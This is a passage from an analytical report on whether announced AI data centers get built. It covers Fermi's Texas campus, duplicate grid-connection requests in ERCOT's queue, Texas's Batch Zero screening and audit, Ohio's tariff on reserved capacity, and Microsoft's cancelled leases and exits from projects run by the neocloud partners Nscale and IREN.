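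A hyperscaler with a strong credit rating is a much better anchor tenant than TensorWave, and 600 MW would be a large data center anywhere. But the prepayment is small. It would cover only 3 or 4% of the land, buildings and utility works for 600 MW, which would cost roughly $5.5 billion to $7 billion at Epoch AI's estimates. Fermi was also promised $150 million a year earlier and never received any of it. Its shares closed at $2.10 on 23 November, according to Earnings Feed's *FRMI*, a tenth of their price at the listing.

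The site has an air permit, cleared land, turbines, and a grid supply that started at 86 MW in January. Baxtel reports that the first turbine arrived in the autumn, but still classes the campus as planned, with an opening in 2028. That date is plausible. Crusoe took 13 months at Abilene to go from the start of vertical construction to first operation, and at the same pace from mid-November 2026, Fermi's first building would start operating in December 2027. The gigawatt promised for the end of 2026 will be at least a year late, and the contracts cover 3.5% of the announced 17 GW, but the project is considerably firmer than it was in April.

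### Who gains from an early announcement

Developers without a customer face a circular problem. Lenders want a signed tenant, tenants want a site with assured power, and securing power requires deposits that the developer may need to borrow. Publicity is one way out, because it can attract a tenant. This is the innocent explanation for many early announcements, and I see no reason to doubt it in most cases.

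In June 2025, the power company APR Energy announced a potential 400 MW campus in Texas and openly said it was "currently seeking data center developers, hyperscalers, and AI partners". A developer can also announce a large total in good faith because tenants like room to grow. TensorWave's lease at Matador, for example, included expansion rights.

The dates are harder to excuse. APR Energy planned its first phase for early 2026, then less than a year away, although it had no customer and no experience developing data centers. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis note that it can take more than four years to go from buying land to delivering a data center. They had found no further news of the project by June 2026.

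Landowners gain because a credible promise of power raises the value of a site. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a thriving market in "powered land", in which companies such as Lancium and Cloverleaf sell or lease sites that have a grid connection or are likely to get one soon. People close to a landowner may also try to profit. Goldenstein (2026), in *Texas Tech chair pushed Fermi data center for lucrative deals*, reports that Cody Campbell, who chairs the board of Fermi's landlord, pressed Neugebauer for a controlling role and for a contract for his own oil and gas company. The contract would have been worth millions of dollars in stock options, whose value depends on the share price.

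A listed company can profit from an announcement long before it has anything to sell. Barchart's *A $6.5 Billion Reason to Buy FRMI Stock Now* reports that Fermi had no revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and lost $188.7 million. *Fermi shares jump ~14% on AMD credit support deal* (Holloway, 2026) reports that its shares rose about 14% in October when AMD backed the 222 MW phase. The TensorWave lease never took effect, but shareholders who sold after the rise kept their gains.

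A big plan helps AI companies negotiate because suppliers compete for big orders. TensorWave intended to install tens of thousands of AMD chips at Matador, which probably explains why AMD was willing to back the building with its own credit. Makers of scarce equipment have less need to compete. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site power systems now commonly prepay 10 to 15% to hold a place in the queue, so an announcement alone does little to secure this equipment.

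Utilities benefit from announcements less directly. A regulated American utility earns a permitted return on the money it invests in lines and power plants, and a forecast of rising demand helps it persuade regulators that the investment is necessary. Announced data centers raise these forecasts, especially when developers request power for one project in several places. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a deal in which Meta pays the utility Entergy to build and operate a dedicated power plant. This protects Entergy's other customers, who could have ended up paying for unused equipment if the utility had spread the cost across everyone's bills and demand had fallen short. The incentive doesn't prove that utilities exaggerate demand. Fermi's local utility, a subsidiary of Xcel Energy, committed to supply 200 MW, or about 1% of the announced campus's capacity.

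Politicians can claim credit for an investment when it is announced, and they may have left office by the time it is delivered. Donald Trump's White House hosted the launch of Stargate, and foreign governments have also made pledges. Fermi originally named its campus the "President Donald J. Trump Advanced Energy and Intelligence Campus". The company also stood to gain from good relations with Washington. Neugebauer told investors that two cabinet secretaries had stepped in during trade talks with Germany to help Fermi get its Siemens turbines.

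### Cheap to announce, cheaper to drop

A developer can announce a project with a press release, a website and perhaps a preliminary agreement on land, none of which obliges it to build. Energy Abundance, for example, announced Data City, a 5 GW campus also in Texas, with 300 MW to start up in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found little on the company's website except a "Contact Us" button. They also found no news since the announcement and no sign of work in satellite images.

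A private developer can let such a project lapse without telling anyone, and the 5 GW will stay in any database whose owner doesn't remove projects with no recent news. Serious developers withdraw quietly too. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that developers increasingly pull a proposal before a formal vote, because opponents in other counties could cite a public rejection. They then redesign the project or take it elsewhere. Hyperscalers hold land in many places and drop some sites that the public never hears about.

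As a listed company, Fermi had to tell investors that its prospective tenant had left. The news cut its share price by a third and led to a lawsuit. Because of such disclosures, failures at listed companies are much easier to document than failures at private ones, so any list of known cancellations is incomplete.

Careless counting can also make a project look delayed when it wasn't. In February 2025 CloudBurst announced a 1.2 GW data center in San Marcos, Texas, with a first phase of 50 MW due in the third quarter of 2026. The project still lacked many approvals, and CloudBurst later moved the date to the fourth quarter. CloudBurst broke ground in November 2025, and the county approved the development, worth over $10 billion, in April 2026. But work on the building's shell had not started when Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June. Under Epoch AI's rule of 150 days between a finished roof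 and first operation, the building would have needed its roof by early August to start operating in 2026.

Some public forecasts nevertheless listed the full 1.2 GW for 2026, 24 times the 50 MW CloudBurst had promised. SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast and has a commercial reason to point out such mistakes, but CloudBurst's own schedule confirms this one. If the first phase slips into 2027, those forecasts will show 1.2 GW of delayed capacity, although only 50 MW will be late.

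## Grid connection requests in Texas and Ohio

Utilities and grid operators also track planned data centers through the interconnection requests in their large-load queues. In August 2026, ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, was considering about 474 GW of requests, 90% of them from data centers. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) attributes these figures to a letter by Governor Greg Abbott. The most power ERCOT's customers have used at once is about 85.5 GW, in August 2023, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). The requests total about five and a half times that record, and nobody expects Texas to add that much demand. The excess includes projects that will fail and duplicate requests for the same project.

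### Why one project files several requests

Jason Carolan of the data-center company Flexential told Latitude Media that a few years ago a developer could get power almost anywhere in the United States within a year. Flexential now asks utilities for plans that reach five to seven years ahead, and it often negotiates with several utilities at once to see which request will work out first. This makes sense for Flexential because if one utility offers a late date, another application may already be further along, and the company can withdraw the requests it doesn't need.

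Take a developer that wants one 500 MW data center and applies to four utilities:

| Utility | Requested | Forecast at a 25% chance | Built |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 MW | 125 MW | 500 MW |
| B | 500 MW | 125 MW | 0 |
| C | 500 MW | 125 MW | 0 |
| D | 500 MW | 125 MW | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 MW | 500 MW | 500 MW |

Adding up the four queues gives four times the real demand, and 1,500 MW of requests will later drop out of the queues even if no data center is cancelled. A forecaster who knew the developer's habits could count each request at a quarter of its size and get the total right, but the forecast for each utility would still be wrong. Three would have planned for 125 MW that never came, and the fourth would be 375 MW short. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about large loads generally: because they cluster in a few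 places, errors about where and when they connect don't average out, and the strain falls on particular substations and lines.

Customers cause a second kind of double counting. Peter Freed, a former director of energy strategy at Meta, told Latitude Media that technology companies receive several bids for the same project and take a while to notice. Rival developers can also each request power for a different site to win the same tenant. These requests are not duplicates, but at most one of the sites will get that tenant.

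Astrid Atkinson, a former Google engineer who runs the grid-software company Camus Energy, told Utility Dive that there are "conservatively" five to ten times more requests than data centers being built. This ratio mixes duplication with failure:

requests per data center built = requests per project ÷ share of projects built

If every project filed four requests, a ratio of five requests per completed project would mean that developers built 80% of their projects, and a ratio of ten would mean they built 40%. If every project filed only one request, the same ratios would mean they built 20% and 10%. The size of a queue is therefore a poor guide to how many projects will be built unless the number of duplicates is known. It usually isn't, because developers hide early work behind shell companies and confidentiality agreements. Zachary Ruzycki, who plans supply for the Minnesota cooperative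 Great River Energy, said there was no good way to tell which requests were duplicates. By early 2025, only one of the 11 campuses proposed in or near Great River's territory, Meta's, had begun construction.

Recorded withdrawals look much lower than expected from Atkinson's ratio. At one of the largest American utilities, applicants or the utility cancelled nearly 30% of the applications from 2024, according to the head of GridUnity, which sells queue-management software. A public database lists 162 withdrawals among 521 requests since 1996, or 31%, but it covers only parts of the country and many old entries have disappeared from it. These figures are compatible with Atkinson's ratio because a developer who has lost interest may have no reason to withdraw.

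### The Texas queue, stage by stage

Demand under study in ERCOT's territory rose from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW in the 11 months to October 2025. Henry's *Large Load Update* also reports that 80 of the projects requested more than 1 GW each. The total then reached 226 GW, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an anonymous compilation of ERCOT's reports, puts it at about 410 GW by March 2026.

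In the figures that ERCOT (2026) published for April, the total was 445.8 GW by 2033. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* supplies the one stage missing from this breakdown, the sites with approval that had not started up:

| Stage, April 2026 | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 GW | 5% |
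| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
| Observed energized | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |

ERCOT's large-load category starts at 75 MW and includes cryptocurrency mines and factories, so data centers, AI or otherwise, account for only part of the 5.9 GW. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) defines that figure as the sum of each site's highest consumption to date, whenever it occurred. The sites may therefore never have drawn 5.9 GW at the same time. When ERCOT approves only part of a request, the remainder goes back into "no studies submitted", so some of the 321 GW in the top row may belong to quite advanced projects.

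The growth of the queue has so far had little visible effect on electricity use. According to ERCOT (2026), peak demand in May 2026 was 77.8 GW, slightly below the 78.4 GW of May 2025, and generation over the month rose by 1.6%. Weather affects these figures, and most of the requests are for later years, but someone looking only at the queue would have expected a larger increase.

### How much requested load appeared, and how late

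ERCOT has compared past requests with what actually connected, because a 2023 state law had allowed much weaker evidence into its forecasts. Before the law, ERCOT counted new large loads only if they had signed contracts. The rules that followed also required it to accept *officer letters*, in which a utility executive attests that a customer is coming even though the customer hasn't signed an interconnection agreement.

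Expected data-center growth by 2030 rose from 29.6 GW in the 2024 forecast to 78 GW in the 2025 forecast, and officer letters supported 55 GW of additional data-center load. Part of the increase came from better coverage, since 17 utilities answered ERCOT's survey in 2025, up from 7 in 2024. The utilities' total forecast for 2031 was 218 GW.

In April 2025 ERCOT's executives Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, presented three findings:

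- New large loads due between 2022 and 2024 entered service about 220 days late on average.
- Data centers due in the same years drew 49.8% of the load they had requested.
- Of the officer-letter load due in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025.

They proposed to adjust the forecast accordingly, although they rounded the delay down to 180 days. For a 1 GW data center with a signed contract, the sum is:

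1,000 MW × 0.498 = 498 MW

For one with only an officer letter, both discounts apply:

1,000 MW × 0.554 × 0.498 ≈ 276 MW

If the utility had given 1 January 2027 as the start date, ERCOT would have moved it to 30 June.

State regulators approved a milder version in June 2025 for planning transmission lines. As Haesler (2025), in *2025 RTP Load Update*, explains, contracted loads went back to 100% and the delay disappeared, while the discounts on officer letters stayed:

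| 1 GW data-center request | ERCOT's proposal, April 2025 | Approved for transmission planning, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | 498 MW, 180 days late | 1,000 MW, on the stated date |
| Officer letter only | 276 MW, 180 days late | 276 MW, on the stated date |

The milder version still reduced the 2031 forecast from 218 GW to between 150 and 156 GW.

These are probably the best public figures on how much requested load materializes, but they don't mean that developers failed to build half of their data centers. A finished site can peak well below its request, because developers request spare capacity and take years to fill a building. The officer-letter discount may also treat late projects as if they were never coming. A project due in December 2024 had two months to start drawing power before ERCOT's February cut-off, but the average delay was more than seven months. Multiplying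 the two discounts may therefore remove some of the same load twice.

Vegas and colleagues examined loads that a utility had considered solid enough to include in a forecast and whose start dates had already passed. Most of the current queue has no interconnection study. Nothing in the paper supports applying the 49.8% to the data centers in the 474 GW, which would give over 210 GW of new load, still two and a half times the record peak.

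The problem returned on a larger scale a year later. The forecast that ERCOT prepared in April 2026 under the required method put peak demand at 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said in a statement quoted by Utility Dive that the company believed this was "higher than expected future load". ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered regulators two possible corrections. The first was to apply a new realization rate, based on computing loads that were due to start up by 1 March 2026. The second was to count only the projects that passed a new screening process called Batch Zero. ERCOT preferred the second option, and the regulators chose it in June.

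Applying a 49.8% realization rate to every site can give a decent forecast of the total, but engineers can't use it to decide where to build power lines. Screening identifies specific projects and their locations, but the forecast is only as reliable as the documents developers submit.

### Senate Bill 6 and Batch Zero

Batch Zero grew out of Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law for electricity users of 75 MW or more. Developers must pay a study fee of at least $100,000, prove they control the site, show they have the money, and contribute to the cost of connecting the site to the grid. They must also disclose *substantially similar requests*, meaning other applications that might lead them to change or drop this one.

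The fee alone won't deter many developers. Karl Rábago, a former Texas utility regulator, told Utility Dive that developers will keep buying places in a queue as long as a place costs less than the likely benefit of having it. If a connection would add $50 million to the value of a site and the developer sees a one in ten chance of using it, the place is worth $5 million. That is fifty times the minimum fee in Texas and five times the $1 million that the Chicago utility ComEd charges applicants for 50 MW or more. Financial security and construction payments are stronger deterrents because they grow with the project.

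Before the law passed, Rábago also doubted that its disclosure rule was specific enough to have much effect. Although the rule can reveal multiple applications from one developer, it doesn't show when different developers are seeking the same tenant.

The law's curtailment terms require new large users to have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when power runs short in an emergency. Extra rules cover data centers that connect at an existing power plant, because they could take electricity that other customers rely on. ERCOT has built a control-room tool to order these sites to reduce their draw. According to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), the arrangement applies only if the plant existed before September 2025. A new plant that starts up together with its data center doesn't reduce anyone else's supply.

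ERCOT used to study large loads one after another, and each new arrival could upset the results for the others. Batch Zero studies them together. *Base load* projects are mature enough to receive all the power they asked for without another study. *Allocated load* projects get whatever ERCOT finds the grid can serve in each year from 2028 to 2032. Developers also had to submit a *dynamic model*, a simulation of how the site would behave during a disturbance on the grid. Vegas gave lawmakers a preliminary count as of 28 July 2026, to which the last column adds the average size:

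| Preliminary status | Projects | Capacity | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 GW | 0.43 GW |
| Eligible, type undecided | 49 | 25 GW | 0.51 GW |
| Eligible as allocated load | 127 | 114 GW | 0.90 GW |
| Excluded, no dynamic model | 47 | 20 GW | 0.43 GW |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW | 0.87 GW |

The rows total about 498 GW, somewhat more than the figure in the governor's letter a few days later, so the two counts probably differ in date or scope. The excluded projects can apply to a later batch.

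The projects without a qualifying study are on average twice as large as those eligible for base load. Developers can request more capacity on an early application for free, but closer to construction they have to pay for whatever they reserve. Large campuses also take longer to prepare. Either way, measuring a queue in gigawatts exaggerates its early stages more than counting projects does.

In June, ERCOT expected somewhat over 100 GW to pass the filter, but by late July 205 GW had qualified. The 65 GW of base load alone would raise the record peak by three quarters. Texan projects may be more advanced than ERCOT believed, or developers may have rushed to meet the entry requirements because missing the batch would delay them by a year. The quality of the paperwork suggests some haste, as only about 18% of the first 290 dynamic models that ERCOT reviewed were acceptable.

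Even a contract doesn't guarantee when a project will be connected. AEP Texas, one of the state's utilities, reported 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030 that comply with Senate Bill 6, according to Data Center Frontier. That is nearly half of ERCOT's record peak demand, but AEP Texas's parent company warns that the timing depends on available resources.

### The governor's audit

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's regulators to verify the data centers in the connection process before letting them proceed. ERCOT paused the batch study the same day. The audit covers about 250 to 300 projects, mostly data centers, with a combined demand of about 200 GW, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). Projects that fail verification or don't respond will lose their place in Batch Zero, according to Inside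 Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. ERCOT plans to file its findings on 10 December 2026.

According to the plan that ERCOT (2026) showed regulators in August, many projects seeking to qualify as base load had to declare that they had ordered equipment with long lead times, hired contractors and confirmed who would use the power. ERCOT accepted a signed declaration for each of these, so an audit could find problems. Projects had to document their control of the site, but an option to buy the land counted, and an option can be cheap. For the audit, ERCOT can ask for the purchase orders and contracts, and it may inspect the sites of projects seeking to start up before April 2027.

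The audit has also held up the most credible projects in the state. ERCOT paused approvals to energize data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more until the verification is complete. At the time, 17 such sites due by the end of 2026 had finished every other step. Their combined demand is expected to reach 6.6 GW within five years, more than the total demand of all the large loads that ERCOT had observed running in April.

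The same plan indicates what could connect soon, because a large load must pass a quarterly stability assessment before it starts up. Six loads totaling about 2 GW were in line for the first quarter of 2027, and up to 17 more totaling 6.9 GW for the second. Together with the 6.6 GW on hold, they total 15.5 GW, about 3% of the 474 GW. Much of this demand will come after the start-up dates, because sites increase their draw over several years.

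### Ohio puts a price on reserved capacity

Ohio's regulators tried to screen connection requests by requiring a financial commitment. Since 2025, AEP Ohio, which serves the Columbus area and is a sister company of AEP Texas, has had a special tariff for new data centers above 25 MW. These data centers must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. Power Magazine's *Phantom Data Centers Didn't Break the Power Grid* lists the 85% rule among several recent attempts to make developers pay for the power they say they will use.

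The rule makes duplicate requests very expensive once a developer signs. If the developer in the earlier example signed for 500 MW with each of four utilities, it would pay for 4 × 425 = 1,700 MW and use at most 500 MW. Padding a request is also expensive. A data center that reserved 1 GW and drew 498 MW, as in ERCOT's study, would pay for 850 MW, or 1.7 times what it used, while one that used its full reservation would pay nothing extra.

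AEP Ohio's pipeline reportedly fell from about 30 GW to about 13 GW when applicants had to commit to these terms. The 17 GW that dropped out may include real demand as well as speculative requests. Some applicants presumably held duplicate requests or had no customer. Others may have kept their project and asked for less power. Some real projects may have moved to another state or switched to on-site generation, in which case the demand still exists and may now be in another utility's queue. Other good projects may have dropped out because their developers couldn't guarantee 12 years of payments. Those developers would most likely be neoclouds or companies without an anchor tenant, since hyperscalers can afford the guarantee.

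Ordinary attrition is enough to explain the whole fall in AEP Ohio's requests from 30 GW to 13 GW. At Atkinson's ratio, 30 GW of requests would lead to only 3 to 6 GW of data centers. Some developers who would have built may still have withdrawn, but checking this would require matching the withdrawn applications, which are mostly confidential, with later requests and construction elsewhere. Local demand seems strong. According to Power Magazine, power meant for Intel's planned chip factory near Columbus has gone to a Meta data center.

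The wider evidence on such filters is mixed. A Flexential executive writes in Power Magazine that developers added half as much capacity to their pipelines from October to December as in the previous quarter, and takes this as a sign that the least committed applicants are leaving. Yet ERCOT's queue grew by more than 200 GW between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Developers may be moving their requests to wherever filing costs least.

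### How Exelon and PJM discount requests

Some utilities publish their own estimates of how much of their pipeline will materialize. Exelon, which owns ComEd and several utilities in the mid-Atlantic states, considers 22% of its 65 GW pipeline through 2040 likely to materialize, or about 14 GW. In 2025 it had described 11 GW as "high-probability" over ten years, and Atkinson advised treating even such screened figures skeptically. Exelon's 22% is a forecast about projects that mostly haven't reached their start dates, so it is weaker evidence than ERCOT's 49.8%, which compares requests with measured load. Exelon's percentage also covers its whole pipeline, while ERCOT's covers only loads that had already been included in a forecast.

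Other utilities are also sceptical of data-center requests but use different methods to forecast demand. In a 2024 Electric Power Research Institute survey of 25 large utilities, ten had data-center requests equal to at least half of their current peak load. None of the ten expected data centers to make up more than 35% of peak load within five years. About 30% of all respondents accepted the requested size and assumed that the load would build up gradually. Another 30% reduced it based on the project's maturity, which they judged by its land, permits, contracts and developer.

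Utilities including AEP Ohio and Exelon's subsidiaries tell PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states, how much large load to add to its forecast, and PJM reviews the evidence. Broadly, it gives full weight to projects with signed service agreements or construction commitments, and it discounts less certain projects and places them in later years. This resembles ERCOT's distinction between contracts and officer letters. PJM can in principle catch a project that appears in two of its utilities' submissions if they disclose enough to identify the customer, but it can't see a duplicate in Texas.

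Mistakes at this stage cost money long before a data center is built. PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year, and it buys more capacity when it forecasts more demand. According to Power Magazine, the total cost rose from $2.2 billion for 2024–25 to $16.4 billion for 2027–28, mainly because of forecast demand from data centers. Electricity customers across the region pay this cost whether or not the data centers are built.

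## Microsoft's cancelled leases and abandoned partner sites

Cloud companies reserve more data-center space than they use, much as developers file more grid requests than they need. When a large customer gives up some of that space, it can look like a collapse in demand. Microsoft has pulled back twice. In early 2025 it dropped leases and preliminary agreements, its rivals took over the sites, and by October it was short of capacity. It was still short in autumn 2026, when it began to leave some of its partners' projects after a series of delays.

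### What Microsoft dropped in 2025

On Friday 21 February 2025, analysts at the brokerage TD Cowen wrote that Microsoft had cancelled US leases totalling "a couple of hundred megawatts". According to *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025), the analysts also wrote that Microsoft had let agreements for more than 1 GW at larger sites expire, had walked away from several deals of about 100 MW each, and was moving some of its planned foreign spending to the United States. The analysts had pieced this together from supplier information, and Microsoft declined to comment.

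TD Cowen also reported that Microsoft had stopped converting *statements of qualifications* into leases. A statement of qualifications usually leads to a lease, which obliges the tenant to pay rent for years, but until the lease is signed the customer can generally leave at little cost. Of the amounts in the note, only the couple of hundred megawatts had clearly reached the lease stage.

The headlines soon lost this distinction. By April they spoke of "2GW of lease cancellations". Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin (2025), in *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze*, objected that the 2 GW consisted entirely of non-binding letters of intent, another kind of preliminary agreement. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, had told its clients about Microsoft's exits in December, two months before TD Cowen's note. They thought that Microsoft had really dropped far more than 2 GW of such letters, but that it was keeping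 all its large binding commitments:

| What happened | Capacity | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases cancelled | About 0.2 GW | Binding | Vlastelica and Purnell |
| Agreements on larger sites expired | Over 1 GW | Preliminary | Vlastelica and Purnell |
| Letters of intent dropped over two quarters | Well over 2 GW | Preliminary | Patel and colleagues |
| Microsoft's own construction frozen | 1.5 GW, due in 2025 and 2026 | Under way | Patel and colleagues |
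| Leases kept | About 5 GW, starting between 2025 and 2028 | Binding | Patel and colleagues |

The second and third rows probably overlap, so adding them would count some sites twice. The cancelled leases were only about 4% as large as the leases Microsoft kept.

Microsoft had a lot of capacity to drop because it had reserved so much. Patel and colleagues estimate that it signed more than 60% of all newly leased capacity between early 2023 and mid-2024. It also held letters of intent across the market, which kept sites away from competitors. A customer with that many reservations will give up a lot of sites even if its business is going well.

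### Weak demand, a lost customer or slow building

TD Cowen first guessed that Microsoft might have more capacity coming than it needed, but stressed that this was only its interpretation. Investors were already nervous because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that it said matched American ones at a fraction of the cost. Shares in the equipment makers Schneider Electric and Siemens Energy fell.

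A second note, on Monday 24 February, gave a different explanation: OpenAI was turning to other suppliers such as Oracle, so the effect on demand for rented data centers was "net neutral". Microsoft had agreed in January to let OpenAI buy computing elsewhere, while keeping a right of first refusal. Microsoft replied to the reports by repeating that it would spend over $80 billion on infrastructure in the fiscal year to June, and added that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its plans in some areas.

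Patel and colleagues found that the frozen construction included several campuses of hundreds of megawatts that already had power and all their permits, so grid delays can't explain why work stopped there. Microsoft had evidently decided that it would need less capacity in 2025 and 2026 than it had planned for.

That decision turned out to be a mistake. In October 2025 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors, "We know we're behind." Microsoft planned to increase AI capacity by 80% within the fiscal year and nearly double its data-center footprint in two years, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that follows the company. It had spent $34.9 billion in one quarter, against a forecast of $30 billion and a planned $80 billion for the whole previous year. CIO Dive reported that it was still struggling with a shortage.

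Other companies had meanwhile taken most of the sites. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) lists Oracle, Meta, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon among those that moved into locations Microsoft had released, which included Phoenix, Chicago, Britain and the Nordic countries. Microsoft's share of the capacity that hyperscalers had leased in advance fell from over 60% at its peak to under 25%. Demand for computing had moved to other companies, so TD Cowen's second note holds up better than its first.

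Slow construction also played a part, mainly at Microsoft's own campus in Wisconsin, where Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe Microsoft meant to house an early version of Stargate. More than two years after groundbreaking, the first phase still wasn't running, and the power lines for a 1.5 GW expansion were not due before mid-2027. The first building at Abilene, by comparison, had taken 16 months. They argue that the slow construction helped drive OpenAI to Oracle. If so, it contributed to the dropped leases by losing Microsoft the customer.

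They also think Microsoft let some of the business go on purpose. OpenAI would have grown to account for nearly half the revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, at lower margins than Azure usually earned. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the pullback was choice and how much was poor execution.

Microsoft rented capacity from neoclouds to make up the shortage, and later took the 900 MW at Abilene that OpenAI had given up. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues call renting from neoclouds the worst option, because Microsoft has to pay the neocloud's margin before it can earn its own. Renting also made Microsoft dependent on how fast young companies could build.

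### Loughton and Nscale's other sites

Nscale, a British neocloud, announced a data center at Loughton, in Essex, in September 2025. It was one of four projects in a contract with Microsoft reportedly worth $24 billion, and the others were in Texas, Portugal and Norway. Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, reports that Nscale planned to have 23,040 Nvidia chips at Loughton by the first quarter of 2027. They would provide 50 MW of AI capacity, which Nscale could expand to 90 MW. The 50 MW figure presumably refers to IT power, since it equals about 2.2 kW per chip, more than a chip draws by itself.

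Grid officials then told Nscale not to expect an adequate supply until the 2030s. In July 2026, The Next Web reported that the grid could not connect the site in time. On 18 October, the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out. *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre weeks before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) notes that the newspaper gave no reason for the decision. Microsoft probably left because it wanted chips in early 2027 and the site might not have power for years.

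Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue" and said it was looking for other ways to power the site. Microsoft told Patrizio that its decision "relates to a single site" (*Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, 2026).

Within three weeks there were reports of more exits. 格隆汇's *微软已退出三个Nscale项目* (2026), a Chinese newswire item of 5 November, reports that Microsoft had left three Nscale projects. One of them may be an expansion in Texas. EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026) links to a Reuters report that Microsoft had passed on a 700 MW stage there. This stage was 14 times the size of Loughton's first phase, but Nscale's 2025 plan had made it optional, so it should never have been counted as Microsoft's contracted power. Microsoft's existing agreement for the Texas site continues, and declining an option is much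 weaker evidence of a retreat than ending a contract.

The same caution applies to good news about Nscale. Microsoft has signed a letter of intent for an Nscale campus in West Virginia, but it dropped gigawatts' worth of such agreements in 2025. Nscale's construction record may also worry its customers. According to Dina, its main site in Norway is six months late and has 6.4 MW running out of a planned 30 MW. Wheatley mentions leaks in the cooling system, trouble with regulators and a fire at a Norwegian site.

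### How late sites lowered Microsoft's spending

Delays at partner sites were common enough to affect Microsoft's reported capital spending. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft forecast capital spending of over $50 billion for the September quarter and about $175 billion for calendar 2026. It spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). On the October call, Hood lowered the forecast for the year to about $170 billion. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that she attributed the low quarterly spending to the late arrival of some capacity Microsoft expected from third parties.

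Microsoft counts *finance leases*, which accountants treat much like purchases, as capital spending. A supplier's delay can therefore lower Microsoft's own capital spending by moving the cost to a later quarter. According to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), some contracts for AI chips had slipped into the first half of 2027, and Microsoft expected its spending to grow faster as that capacity arrived. On this account, Microsoft had only postponed the $5 billion.

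The July forecast shows how easy these figures are to misread. Microsoft had just extended the assumed life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years. Under accounting rules, this turns many future finance leases into operating leases, which don't count as capital spending. The change lowered the 2026 forecast to $175 billion, although Microsoft said its investment plans were otherwise the same. This first reduction came from the accounting change, and only the second reflected late capacity.

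The rest of the results support Hood's explanation, though she has an obvious interest in blaming low spending on suppliers rather than weak demand. Azure grew by 48% in the quarter, above Microsoft's forecast of about 45%, and she said demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results put signed contracts for future revenue at $677 billion, up 73% in a year. The total was roughly flat since June, so the evidence for growing demand is a little weaker than the yearly figure suggests.

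Microsoft responded to the delays by becoming more selective. *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出*, in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, relays a Bloomberg report that some senior Microsoft executives felt "buyer's remorse" about the neocloud deals. They were tightening their scrutiny of projects by Nscale, IREN and Nebius, whose New Jersey site is also running late, and were debating whether to sign any new deals. IREN's and Nebius's shares each fell by about 20% on 5 November. The complaints were about cost as well as delays, so Microsoft might have left some of these projects even if they had been on time.

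### IREN's Horizon buildings

IREN is a former cryptocurrency miner that began moving into AI in 2023. Under a five-year contract worth $9.7 billion, it is building four data centers, Horizon 1 to 4, for Microsoft at Childress, Texas. It had said the servers would be installed starting in 2026.

Microsoft accepted Horizon 1 late, in August 2026, and IREN attributed the delay to an equipment shortage. Horizon 4 was much further behind. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) describes a satellite image from 21 October in which the research firm Aterio saw no backup generators or cooling systems at the building. Aterio thought IREN might not hand it over by the end of the year. A delay seems likely, since crews would have had only ten weeks to install and test the equipment.

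IREN and Microsoft revised the schedule at the end of October, and completion may now take weeks or months longer. EconoTimes reports concern about wiring at the unfinished site. IREN did not comment on this, while Microsoft said that companies adjust large infrastructure plans as circumstances change. IREN attributed another delay to a networking equipment upgrade, which it said had moved the start of service for some capacity to January or February 2027. It did not name the customer, so it is unclear whether this capacity is Microsoft's. The Information's sources said that higher borrowing costs had also strained IREN.

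IREN also moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). Its AI cloud business earned $200 million in the latest quarter, or $800 million annualized, so it would have to grow fivefold to reach the target.

The Information's sources named IREN as one of the late suppliers behind Microsoft's lower spending, although nobody outside the companies knows how much of the $5 billion it accounts for. The contract averages about $2.4 billion per building:

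$9.7 billion ÷ 4 ≈ $2.4 billion

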